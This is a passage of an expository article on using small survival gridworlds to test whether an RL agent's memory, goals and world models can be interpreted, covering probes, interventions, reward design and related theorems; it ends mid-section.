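# Small survival environments as tests of whether an agent's internal design can be interpreted

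## What a survival gridworld is and what it means to interpret an agent's design

A survival gridworld is a simulated world of square cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time and must gather food, and in some versions water, to stay alive. The agent is a computer program, usually a small neural network whose behaviour comes from training, not from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers build these worlds to study which parts of the program produce its behaviour and how those parts connect. An agent that reliably finds food may store a map of its surroundings, or it may follow a routine that happens to work there. Interpreting the agent's design means finding out which it does, by examining and altering its internals as well as watching it move.

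Small worlds suit this work because the experimenter has a complete record of what is true at every step and can read every number in the network. Hayes kept the foraging task small for that reason in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026). *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an agent that must infer a hidden sorting rule, recommends trying interpretability methods in small environments before applying them to larger agents.

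### One episode, step by step

An episode is one life of the agent. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses about the simplest setup for this: 104 cells divided into rooms, a food source in a corner of each room, and an energy level from 0 to 100. Each step in such a world goes as follows.

1. The agent receives an observation, such as the contents of the cells around it and a reading of its energy level.
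2. It selects an action: a move in one of four directions, or staying put. Some worlds add a separate action for eating.
3. The world updates. The agent changes cell unless a wall is in the way, and its energy falls by one unit. If it was standing on food, its energy also rises by a fixed gain.
4. If the energy level has reached zero, the agent dies and the episode ends. Otherwise the next step begins.

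With g for the gain from food, and f equal to 1 when the agent stands on food at step t and 0 when it does not, the energy level E follows

E(t+1) = min(100, E(t) − 1 + g·f(t)).

Stepping onto the food uses a unit like any other move, and the gain arrives one step later. An agent that has 12 units left and is 15 moves from the nearest food is still alive and able to move, but no sequence of actions can save it. It made the fatal mistake earlier in the episode.

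### Policy, memory and reward

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes and remembers into an action. It can be a simple instruction, such as "if food is to the left, move left", or a network with a million weights. Memory matters because most of these worlds are partially observable, meaning that the agent sees only part of the world's state at each step. For example, a forager that sees only the four adjacent cells can't see food two cells away, and two corridors may look identical to it even though only one has food at the end.

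Matt Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, writes the policy of such an agent as two functions. Let M be the set of possible memory states, A the actions and Ω the observations. Then

π: M → A selects an action from the current memory, and

U: M × A × Ω → M updates the memory from its old content, the action and the new observation.

For a forager, U might record that a step to the left brought food into view, and π might use that record to return to the food fifty steps later. A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers, called the recurrent state, which the network recomputes at every step from the previous list and the new observation. A feedforward network carries nothing over from one step to the next. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, trained both kinds to forage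 in a three-dimensional world with a hunger variable. When the agents had no direct reading of their own satiety, only the recurrent ones could estimate it from what had happened to them.

Reward is a number that the world returns after each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. The total is usually the sum of γ^(t−1)·r(t), where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Sokoloski and colleagues set the reward at every frame equal to the agent's current satiety, so training favoured behaviour that kept the agent fed. Reward is part of the training procedure, and a trained agent need not contain anything that corresponds to it.

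### Behaviour and internal design

An agent's behaviour is what it does in the situations it meets. Its internal design is the set of parts that produce that behaviour and the connections among them. The parts might include a memory, a goal, a world model (an internal representation that can be used to predict the consequences of actions) and a planner, which compares possible sequences of actions before the agent acts.

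Survival time is a poor guide even to behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of behavioural tests for AI systems, uses "equifinality" for cases in which different policies earn the same score. In one of its examples, two programs repair faulty code and both pass every test, but one hardcodes answers to the failing cases and the other corrects the underlying fault. Examining the sequence of actions reveals the difference. Design is harder to infer, because two agents may take the same actions for different reasons. An agent moving towards food may be planning its route, choosing each move from memory or following a simple heuristic. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) consider these very difficult to tell apart from behaviour alone.

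*When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example because its foraging strategies were written by hand and the design of each is documented. Every simulated day, the agent leaves its home in one corner of a grid and must get past barriers to reach a single food cell, usually in the opposite corner. The strategies include a reflex, a remembered route and a planner.

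| Strategy | What it uses | If the food moves overnight | If a new barrier blocks the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A sense like smell that marks the moves which shorten the distance to food; no memory | Heads for the new place | Can get stuck in a dead end |
| Path | The last action it took at each location the day before | Walks to the old place | Has only an illegal move to offer, and fails |
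| ProbMap | Dated records of food, barriers and empty cells, which it turns into a probable map and a planned path | Plans for the old place, then revises its records | Records the barrier and plans again |

Suppose the grid is ten cells by ten, has no barriers and has not changed since yesterday. The greedy agent needs 18 moves, because on open ground every move that shortens the distance is part of some shortest route. The route-follower also needs 18 if yesterday's walk was direct, and so does the planner once its records cover the way. Neither step counts nor a film of the walk could distinguish the three agents. Looking at the stored data might also mislead, because the planner's finished plan and the remembered route are both tables that assign an action to each location. The two tables were produced differently, but the difference shows only when something changes.

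Differences in score between agents are larger in harder worlds. As Madani and colleagues enlarged the grid and added barriers, agents that used memory well increasingly outperformed a mostly greedy agent, eventually reaching food in less than a twentieth as many steps. This held as long as the world did not change too fast and the agent's estimate of its own position stayed fairly good. A high score in such a world is evidence that an agent does not rely on reflex alone, but it does not show which more elaborate design the agent uses.

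Wilson formalises the gap between behaviour and design. Two agents with the same set of memory states are behaviourally equivalent if, in every deterministic world and from every starting point, one step leaves them with the same memory, world state and reward. Their update rules may still differ, because they need to agree only on the actions the agents actually choose. The three foragers differ much more than this, because their memories hold different kinds of things.

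An agent's behaviour can reveal some of what it has learned. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent is competent enough across a wide enough range of goals, an algorithm can recover the rules of its world from its policy alone, without inspecting the network. This shows that the agent has learned the real dynamics to within some error, but not what representation it uses to choose its actions. An agent trained only to stay fed may also not be general enough for the theorem to apply.

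An agent may also use a strategy other than a reflex, a memorized route or planning. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined a transformer, a network that uses a stored history of inputs, after training it on gridworld and maze tasks. When the network chose a move, it relied heavily on memories of places near its current position and near the goal, and hardly at all on the places in between, which a planner working through the route would have needed. The study also found no sign that the network followed a gradient of learned values, and placed its strategy outside the usual division between agents that plan with a model and agents that do not. A tester who considers only maps and habits can therefore be confident in a classification that doesn't fit the agent.

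### Probes and interventions

Researchers mostly use two tools to examine an agent's internal activity. The first is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen fact from that activity, such as the direction of a food patch that is now out of sight. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the linear version as a standard way to measure what a network has learned, and notes earlier uses of it to study planning in reinforcement-learning agents. A probe's result needs to be compared with an observation baseline, which is the same probe trained on what the agent currently sees, because finding the food's direction in the network's activity is not evidence of memory if the food is in plain view.

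A successful probe shows that information is present in the agent, but not that the agent uses it. In *From Memories to Maps*, a probe could decode the value of each position from a gridworld agent with high accuracy, even though the agent did not appear to use value to choose its moves. Researchers therefore need a second tool, the intervention, in which they deliberately change the agent's internal activity, inputs or weights to see how its behaviour changes. If altering the stored direction of the food makes the agent go the other way, the agent was using that information.

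An early example shows what an intervention can and cannot establish. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, used simulated evolution to produce recurrent networks of 15 to 50 neurons that foraged in a walled grid. Poison lay throughout the grid, but food lay only in one corner zone. Successful agents, with or without a sensor for their absolute position, developed a single "command neuron" that was active outside the food zone and quiet inside it. Clamping the neuron on made the agent explore in straight lines wherever it was, while clamping it off made the agent graze, turning aside to inspect whatever lay next to it.

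So the signal had the same effect in both groups, but it depended on different information in each. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues showed this by moving the food zone to a different wall. In agents with the position sensor, the neuron kept marking the old corner, and their foraging score fell to nearly zero. In agents without it, the neuron's quiet region moved with the food, and they foraged as before. Their neuron fell silent after a meal and grew more likely to fire as time passed without another, so it was a short-term memory of eating rather than a sense of place. Clamping the neuron had correctly identified its effect on behavior, but finding out what drove it required changing the world.

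### Why survival

In the task of Madani and colleagues, the agent has to reach the food. The episode ends when it does, and getting lost only wastes steps. A survival task differs in several ways that matter for interpreting the agent.

A survival gridworld has an internal variable, such as the agent's energy. The same view of the same food can require different actions at energy 90 and at energy 10, so a competent policy has to account for the agent's own condition. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) set up a grid in which the agent had to eat, avoid poison and regulate its energy, and gave no positive reward for eating as such. The paper calls this "fundamentally different" from a food-capturing task. The energy level is also convenient to look for inside the network, because its true value is recorded at every step.

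Needs can also compete. Tyrrell's *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993) introduced the problem with a zebra that is short of food and water and can see a predator nearby. Recent worlds reproduce parts of this problem. In AffectWorld, introduced in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), hunger and thirst can each kill the agent. ForageWorld, introduced in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), adds fatigue and predators. If an agent abandons food for water while the scene around it stays the same, something inside it has changed. It may be a goal representation, meaning internal activity or weights that specify what the agent is currently pursuing, but a simple threshold on thirst could produce the same switch.

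Staying alive has no natural end point either. An agent that eats will need to eat again, and where food runs out and grows back, knowledge of old patches remains useful. Experimenters still usually impose a time limit, which shortens the period over which memory can help.

Finally, an agent's errors show up as death, so nobody has to grade them. But death may come long after the error that caused it, and it doesn't identify that error. Sokoloski and colleagues found that recurrent agents outlived feedforward ones, but had to count which objects each kind picked up to learn why. On the visually simplest task, both kinds told food from poison equally well, so the recurrent agents' longer lives must have come from better behaviour rather than better vision.

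### Where the idea came from

These worlds are much older than the attempts to interpret the agents in them. In 1961 Masanao Toda invented the "Solitary Fungus Eater", an imaginary robot that mined uranium and lived on fungus, and Pfeifer (1994) later named a series of robots after it. Stewart Wilson (1986) helped to found the study of simulated animals with *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal*, and his grid of trees and food is one of the early worlds that Tyrrell reviews. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) put agents with an energy level, a health level and a neural network among plants and carnivores, and found that learning and evolution together kept populations alive better than either alone. Tyrrell brought in the concerns of behavioural ecology, the study of how behaviour serves survival and reproduction, and warned that differences in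 performance are useful only once one understands the reasons for them. Machine learning researchers later adopted grids as tests for reinforcement learning that needed little computation, and generally cared most about the score. Work from 2025 and 2026 puts reinforcement learning agents in worlds like those built to simulate animals, and examines their networks with tools from neuroscience and interpretability.

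### What a tester has to establish

Explaining how a foraging agent works requires answering a series of questions, and a weak answer to an early question undermines the later answers.

1. Does the world require the part in question? An agent that can see all the food has no use for a memory of where food was.
2. What does the agent's internal activity carry beyond the current observation, and how far back does it reach?
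3. Which of that information does the agent act on? A change to its internals should change its movements in the way the interpretation predicts.
4. Does the agent hold goals and plan towards them, or do simpler rules produce the same walk? A demanding test is retargeting, which means changing the goal representation so that the agent competently pursues something else, such as water in place of food.
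5. Does the method give the right answer on a known-design agent, one whose workings its makers wrote or planted?
6. When two interpretations both fit the evidence, what would show that one of them is wrong?
7. How much of the answer holds for larger systems, where nobody has a cell-by-cell record of the truth?

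## Building the world so that the agent needs the parts you want to find

Training favours whatever keeps the agent alive, so an agent is unlikely to develop a memory, a map or a system of priorities that it has no use for in its world. A researcher who wants to study one of these parts has to start with the rules of the world: where the food is, whether it comes back, what the agent can see and what can kill it.

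### Which rules create which needs

An agent needs memory when its food is out of sight. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Forager* by changing only how far an agent could see. Forager is a grid whose edges wrap around, and its food is mushrooms that grow back. In one experiment, morels worth 30 points each grew slowly on one side of a gap. Oyster mushrooms worth 1 point and deathcaps worth −1 point grew much faster on the other side. The best plan is to eat oyster mushrooms and cross the gap whenever the morels have grown back.

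The agent was a network without memory, and it saw a square window centred on itself. With the widest windows, up to 15 cells across, it could see the morels return, and it did about as well as a search program given the location of everything. With a window of 7 cells, it stayed among the oysters and rarely visited the morels. With 3 or 5 cells, it could not see across the gap and wandered without much direction.

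Even when the world hides things, though, an agent may need little memory. In another experiment, the rewards of the mushrooms switched every 250,000 steps with no signal. Tang and colleagues gave a memoryless agent one extra input, a running average of its recent rewards, and it sometimes matched the search program. A researcher who built this world hoping to find an internal map might find only a running average of recent rewards. The agents also kept learning throughout the experiment. When Tang and colleagues froze the weights halfway, every agent did worse, including the recurrent ones, so the changing weights held some information about the current rewards. To study memory in the recurrent state, a researcher needs to freeze the weights first.

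If a food or water patch runs out and grows back, the agent has to decide when to leave and when to return, rather than finding it once and staying. In ForageWorld the food is cows, which appear at fixed points and drift outwards. Their total number is capped, so eating them empties a neighbourhood for a while. The lakes never run dry, so only food requires this kind of timing. AffectWorld makes the agent leave its water through a third bodily variable, suffocation, which worsens on water cells and recovers elsewhere.

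Giving an agent several needs makes it useful to track which is most urgent, but only if the most urgent need changes. In experiments by Grimbly and colleagues, agents received noisy readings of their own bodies and had a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among those readings. One version gave extra accuracy to whichever need it believed was most urgent, and another always gave it to hunger. On easy layouts, where hunger was the dominant need, both survived 83% of the time. When food and water took turns as the dominant need, the flexible version's survival rate was 23.5 percentage points higher. Adding thirst to a world therefore does little to select for agents that track priorities if an agent can survive by always putting hunger first.

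An agent needs a general way to find food when the map changes between episodes. If the map stays the same, training can store a good route in the weights. ForageWorld generates a new arena for each episode, but the arena is always the same size and the agent always starts at its centre, so training can still build in a fixed frame of reference. AffectWorld has twelve layouts but keeps the same one for a run of 100 trials, so its agents can learn their own grid. This suits a study of learning better than a test of general navigation.

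### Five worlds compared

*Craftax* (2024) introduced the fast-running survival game that Simmons-Edler and colleagues modified to make ForageWorld. The table compares both with AffectWorld, Forager and Hayes's 7×7 energy task. The horizon is the maximum number of steps in an episode.

| World | Grid | What the agent sees | Needs | Horizon | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForageWorld | 96 × 96, new each episode | The 9 × 11 cells around it, its own condition and its inventory | Food, drink, sleep, health | 100,000 steps | Paid each step according to how many of four reserves are above half |
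| 7×7 energy task | 7 × 7, with three resources and three threats | Seven numbers: noisy directions to the nearest resource and threat, energy, time elapsed, contact with food | Energy | 40 steps | Gains for eating; penalties for threats and for failed attempts to eat |
| AffectWorld | 6 × 6, twelve layouts | Its position, the resource on its cell, noisy readings of its body | Hunger, thirst, suffocation | 60 steps | None; the agent picks plans that it expects to keep its body near full and its readings informative |
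| Craftax | Up to 96 × 96 | The 9 × 11 cells around it | Food, drink, energy, health | Long; death ends it early | Achievements in the game |
| Forager | Any size, with edges that wrap around | A square window, 3 to 15 cells wide in one experiment | None; the agent cannot die | No end; up to 10 million steps in the experiments | The value of each mushroom |

The worlds differ in size by a factor of hundreds, but size is a poor guide to what they require of an agent. AffectWorld is the smallest and one of the harshest. Its body readings run from 0 to 5. Hunger and thirst each use up one unit per step, and the agent dies if either reading reaches zero, so it lasts only five steps without food or water. Grimbly and colleagues gave a planner the true rules, and it still survived only about 66% of trials. A planner like this is a useful reference in any such world because it shows how much of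 a trained agent's failure a better world model could fix.

The food in Hayes's task does not grow back, so agents gain nothing by returning to an old site. Memory matters because the cues are unreliable, and Hayes varies their reliability across ten versions of the task. With the basic cues, the best agent completed the task safely and efficiently in 98% of episodes. The best rate fell to 41% when the contact signal arrived two steps late and to 26% with no contact signal. No agent succeeded in the hardest version, so it can't show what a successful agent needs. Hayes also gives every trained agent a hand-built trace, a fading record of recent cues. This trace supplies some of the memory the task requires, so training puts less pressure on the network to develop its own.

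ForageWorld's reward contains a loophole. At each step the agent receives

R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)),

where sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four reserves are above the threshold. By the formula, an agent with all four above 5 earns 0.5, but it still earns 0.3 with one reserve low and 0.1 with two low. The reward turns negative only when three are low. Starvation and extreme thirst damage health, so total neglect is still dangerous, but an agent that habitually lets two reserves sit below half is not ignoring its training.

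### A corridor that can be survived without memory

Loopholes also occur in the rules of the world itself, even in a world as small as a corridor of seven cells with food at cells 1 and 7. Food returns to its cell 12 steps after the agent eats it. The agent starts at cell 1, having just eaten, with an energy of 10. At each step it moves left, moves right or waits, and each of these uses one unit of energy. When it reaches food, it eats at once and its energy returns to 10. It dies if its energy reaches zero. It can see its own position and energy, but not the food.

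An agent that stays at cell 1 dies at step 10, two steps before the food comes back. An agent that walks to the other end reaches cell 7 after six steps with 4 units left, eats, and gets back to cell 1 at step 12, just as the food there returns. It has to keep alternating between the ends to survive. The builder of this world might conclude that a surviving agent must remember which end it visited last.

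The table gives the agent's energy at each cell.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking right | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4, then eats |
| Walking left | 4, then eats | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Walking left with a pause at cell 6 | 3, then eats | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9, then 8 | 10 |

At almost every cell, you can tell the agent's direction of travel from its energy reading. At cell 3, for example, a reading of 8 means the agent came from cell 1, and a reading of 6 means it came from cell 7. The exception is cell 4, where the reading is 7 in both directions. A memoryless agent must take the same action there each time, so it seems to be stuck.

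The agent can avoid the problem by waiting for one step at cell 6 on its way left. It then reaches cell 4 with 6 units instead of 7, so no reading occurs on both the leftward and rightward trips. A full lap takes 13 steps, which gives the food plenty of time to return, and the agent can survive indefinitely by following a fixed list of readings and actions. It stores nothing and uses its energy gauge as memory, since the gauge shows how long ago it last ate.

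Someone examining this agent's network could easily misread it. A probe for "which end did it last eat at?" might succeed, since the network has to combine position and energy to choose a direction. The observation baseline should expose the mistake, but a linear one would not. High energy means "heading right" near cell 1 and "heading left" near cell 7, so no weighted sum of the two readings separates the directions. The baseline has to be flexible enough to combine the readings as the agent does.

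Once the energy gauge is hidden, the agent needs one bit of memory. It sees only its position, so without memory a fixed rule must assign one action to each cell. The rule must be "go right" at cells 2 to 6, or the agent never reaches cell 7. After eating at cell 7 on step 6, the agent steps left to cell 6, and the rule sends it straight back. It dies at step 16, two steps before the food at cell 7 returns. Choosing directions at random only delays its death, because a rule that can take the agent across in both directions also has some chance of failing on each crossing.

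If the builder leaves the energy hidden but lets the agent see both food sites, memory becomes unnecessary again. The agent can walk towards any food it sees and, when it sees none, go to cell 4 and wait. After eating at cell 7 on step 6, it reaches cell 4 on step 9, sees the food return at cell 1 on step 12 and gets there on step 15 with one unit of energy left. On the way back, it reaches cell 4 just as the food at cell 7 returns. The cycle then repeats every 15 steps.

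A world can therefore allow designs that its builder did not intend, and a change made for other reasons can allow a new one. In a tiny world, the builder can check for them exhaustively. With position as the only observation and three actions, the corridor allows only 2,187 fixed rules, so a computer can try them all. In larger worlds, builders usually train a network without memory instead and see how well it performs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did this in ForageWorld, where the network without memory performed much worse than a recurrent one. This is weaker evidence than an exhaustive search gives, because training may have missed a good memoryless strategy.

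### What a hunger signal adds

Sokoloski and colleagues had already measured how much an energy gauge helped trained agents in their three-dimensional foraging world. The world had ten kinds of object, and each kind changed the agent's satiety by a fixed amount, from −25 to +50, with satiety capped at 100. They trained feedforward and recurrent networks, each with and without a direct reading of satiety. Agents with the reading lived much longer, and recurrent agents with it lived longest on every task.

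The agents with the gauge were better at waiting to eat, but not noticeably better at telling food from poison. A meal worth 50 points wastes 30 of them if the agent eats it at a satiety of 80, and agents with the gauge often paused in front of food until they were hungry enough to use it. They spent more than twice as much time standing still as agents without the gauge, and they wasted much less food.

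Recurrent agents without the gauge could work out their satiety, yet they wasted more food than the feedforward agents. In the corridor, one bit of memory and an energy gauge are interchangeable in theory, but they were not in these trained agents, even though the recurrent networks carried the relevant variable. The study repeated each training run only three times, but the pattern held across its four visual tasks. Displaying the agent's energy can therefore affect which behaviours training is likely to find, as well as which ones are possible.

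### When memory is unavoidable

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that an agent needs memory to perform near-optimally in some tasks. In these tasks, a hidden condition is fixed at the start of each episode. Suppose any near-optimal agent is likely to reach the same observed state under two different conditions, and every action that is good there under one condition is bad under the other. Then, when a near-optimal agent reaches that state, its memory must differ between the two conditions.

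The theorem also gives a minimum for how much they differ. The measure is total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions of memory contents are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It must be at least

1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ·γ^t·g) for each condition.

Here ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible total reward, ρ is a lower bound on the chance of reaching the shared state, t is the step at which the agent reaches it, γ is the discount factor on later rewards, and g is the reward lost by a wrong action there. For a perfect agent ε is zero, so the memories cannot overlap at all. If g is 10, ρ·γ^t is 0.9 and ε is 1, each η is about 0.11 and the distance is at least 0.78.

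A modified corridor meets these conditions. In each life, food lies at only one end, and a light in an alcove beside cell 4 shows which end. The agent starts in the alcove and steps out into cell 4, where it can no longer see the light. From there it should go left in some lives and right in others, so a good agent must remember which end the light indicated.

The theorem does not apply directly to the original corridor, because the direction there changes within a single life. It would not cover the pausing agent anyway, because it requires that near-optimal agents can't avoid the ambiguous state. Pausing avoids that state, and carries no penalty when only survival counts. A builder who wants to make memory necessary should therefore make sure that the agent can't avoid the ambiguous reading without a large penalty, and that a wrong choice there is also heavily penalized.

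### Does survival select for a world model?

Remembering a light requires much less than a model of the world. One argument for why training would produce such a model starts from limited storage. A network can learn responses to familiar situations and blend them when it meets something new. This works as long as similar-looking situations call for similar actions and the learned responses cover the world densely enough. The corridor is an easy case because it has only 70 combinations of position and energy. Blending fails if a world keeps producing situations unlike any the network has learned. The agent then does better if it infers the state of the world and works out an action for that state, so training favours parts that can do this.

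This pressure depends on how often situations that look alike to the agent require different actions. A large number of situations is not enough. Three resources and three threats can occupy separate cells of a 7×7 grid in about 280 million ways, but Hayes's agents receive an arrow to the nearest resource, and following it is sensible in a great many of those layouts. A hand-written rule of this kind did far better than random behaviour, though worse than the trained agents.

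The argument also doesn't establish a need for planning, because an agent with a model of its situation might calculate an action directly, without comparing possible futures. *Intelligence without representation* (Brooks, 1991) opposes the case for a world model, on the grounds that the world is its own best model. An agent that can keep looking at the world has less need for an internal copy, and the pausing agent in the corridor manages by looking again.

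*General agents contain world models* proves that for one class of agents a world model is unavoidable. The theorem places these conditions on the world:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- Its rules do not change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state.

The agent must accept goals as input and follow a deterministic policy. The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this state, then that one", and alternatives between such sequences. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

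√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a cell yields a mushroom with unknown probability P. In the proof, the experimenter extracts P by giving the agent a series of choices. Each is a goal of the form "either go left first and then find a mushroom on at most k of n visits, or go right first and find one on more than k". A competent agent picks the more likely alternative, so its first move reveals which one that is. As the experimenter raises k from zero, the agent switches from right to left near k = nP. If n is 20 and the agent switches at about k = 6, P is roughly 0.3.

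Long goals are essential. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.75 for two-step goals, which makes the bound worthless, and 0.11 for fifty-step goals. The same paper proves that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its policy. The guarantee seems conservative. In a test world with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model still had a low average error.

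A single-purpose survival agent does not meet the conditions. The most serious problem is that it has one fixed objective and cannot be given other goals, so an experimenter cannot offer it the choices that the proof uses to recover the model. Death is also a problem because no action leads out of it, although one could treat the start of a new episode as the next step. A third problem is that most survival gridworlds hide part of the state from the agent.

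The last of these is the easiest to deal with. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden worlds and to agents that act partly at random. For random policies in a fully observed world, the extension requires δ below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also shows that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough. But the agent must still be able to pursue many different goals on request, and training a forager only to stay alive doesn't require this.

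In the corridor, for example, the pausing agent returns to each end every 13 steps, so the same policy would succeed if food grew back in 5, 9 or 13 steps. You can't work out the true regrowth time from the policy, because the agent didn't need that information to succeed.

*General agents contain world models* suggests a link between survival and world models. An animal that had to get many different either-or choices right the first time, because a mistake could kill it, would need the kind of competence the theorem assumes. Here the variety of choices matters as much as the danger. A researcher could add this variety to a survival world by training the forager to follow increasingly long sequences of instructions, such as "drink, then eat, then reach the north wall". Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to estimate the value of a rich set of short-term test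 goals, a decoder can approximately recover the local rules of the world from that memory. This result also depends on a variety of goals that ordinary foraging doesn't supply.

### Agents with and without world models

These theorems concern what an agent must contain. Another approach is to train agents with and without an explicit world model and compare their behaviour with a known optimum. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) does this for the decision to leave a depleting patch.

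Under the marginal value theorem, a result from behavioural ecology, a forager maximises its long-run rate of intake by leaving a patch when the current yield falls to the average for the whole environment, travel time included. The farther apart the patches are, the longer the forager should stay in each.

In the study's world there are two patches, and the reward on the nth step inside one is 30·e^(−0.01n). With x steps of travel between patches, the average reward per step is

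E(n) = (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n)) / (x + n).

For patches 3 cells apart, E is highest at n = 24. The 24th step yields 23.60, just above the average of 23.59, and the 25th would yield only 23.36. For patches 9 cells apart, the best stay is 40 steps.

Fonseca and colleagues trained three algorithms on four maps, with the patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 cells apart. DreamerV2 learns a model from real experience to predict what will happen next, and trains its policy on sequences generated with that model. PPO and R2D2 have no such model and train their policies directly on real experience. DreamerV2 stayed in patches for close to the optimal time on all four maps, though it tended to stay slightly too long, as animals do. PPO stayed much too long, and on average it stayed longest on the map where it should have left soonest. R2D2 failed to learn the task and was left out of the comparison.

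The result fits the idea that a world model helps with timing, but it is weak evidence for the title's claim. The experiment compared one model-based algorithm with only one working alternative, using three training runs for each and untuned settings. The algorithms also differ in many ways besides the world model, and R2D2's complete failure suggests that the settings may have mattered a great deal.

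The world also does little to isolate the ability in question. Each patch darkens as its reward declines, so the agent can see how depleted the patch is and doesn't need to predict it. The colour doesn't show when to leave, because that depends on the distance between patches. The reward should have fallen to 79% of its starting value when the patches are 3 cells apart and to 67% when they are 9 apart. But the penalty for poor timing is small. By the study's own formula, an agent that stays 48 steps when it should stay 24 loses only about 5% of its average reward. An agent whose timing is far from optimal may therefore have had little incentive to improve it.

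A sharper test would compare the same network with and without training to predict, hide the colour of the patches, and make them decline fast enough that leaving late loses substantial reward. Adding an energy level would make this a survival task. Currently, an agent that leaves too late collects less reward but never starves.

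## Reading what the agent remembers

An agent that survives in a world that requires memory must be storing something, but its survival doesn't show what it stores or how far back its memory goes. Researchers find out by training probes on its recurrent state. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to compare the results with, and what we can conclude from ForageWorld, the most detailed study of this kind, depends heavily on that choice.

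### The probing procedure

1. Freeze the agent's weights and run it for many episodes. At every step, record the recurrent state h along with true facts about the world, such as the agent's position and the location of the nearest food.
2. Choose a fact y for the probe to predict. It can concern the past, the present or the future, and each time offset needs its own probe. Predicting where the agent was 50 steps ago is a different task from predicting where it will be in 50 steps.
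3. Set whole episodes aside for testing.
4. Fit the probe on the remaining episodes.
5. Compare its error on the test episodes with chance and with an observation baseline.

When the fact is a number or a pair of coordinates, the usual probe is ridge regression. It predicts ŷ = A·h + b, choosing A and b to minimise

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − (A·hᵢ + b)‖² + α‖A‖².

The first term is the squared error over all recorded steps. The second penalises large weights, and α sets how strongly. For a network with 512 recurrent units and a target with two coordinates, A has 2 rows and 512 columns. If H holds one recurrent state per column, Y holds the matching facts, and both have their averages subtracted, the solution is

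A = Y·Hᵀ·(H·Hᵀ + α·I)⁻¹.

Without the penalty, the inverse may not exist. Some units in the ForageWorld agents stayed inactive for entire episodes, and ordinary regression can't assign a definite weight to a unit that never changes.

A linear probe is deliberately weak. A more powerful probe might compute the fact from other information in the recurrent state, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the agent had computed it.

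For facts that are categories, researchers use logistic regression instead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, their probes predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which direction. The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

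### Why whole episodes

The third step matters because neighbouring moments in an episode are nearly identical. *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (Berg, 2025), a master's thesis, shows the effect of skipping it. Berg, who also co-wrote the ForageWorld study, trained a ridge probe on a random 75% of the steps in a single episode and tested it on the rest. The probe appeared to predict where the agent would be 1,000 steps later, which is not plausible.

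Recurrent states change smoothly, and states far apart in time look different, so the probe could identify roughly when each test state had occurred. It could then estimate the agent's position from the training steps just before and after. The error rose when Berg trained the probe on 30 episodes at once. When Berg also trained it on only the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the last 25%, the error at long offsets rose to the chance level, as expected of a sound test.

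Simmons-Edler and colleagues used the same split in time. This split removes most of the leakage, but the training and test steps still come from the same arenas, so a probe might learn that a particular lake lies north of the start and use that fact in the test steps. They varied the number of arenas to check that the probes did not rely on such cues. Testing on new arenas would rule the problem out directly. For example, *From Memories to Maps* split its data by task, and Bush and colleagues tested their probes on a separate set of levels.

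Splitting the data by episode supports a conclusion about one trained network. To draw a conclusion about a type of agent, researchers need several networks trained from different random seeds. They have to refit the probe for each network, because unit 17 in one has no particular relation to unit 17 in another. If they try many targets and settings, they should choose among them using some seeds and report the results on others.

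### What the observation baseline takes away

The corridor world, which has seven cells and food at both ends, shows how much the baseline can matter. An agent that walks back and forth without pausing completes a cycle every 12 steps. If a probe predicts the direction of travel perfectly from the agent's recurrent state, what the agent can see determines how much of that score reflects memory.

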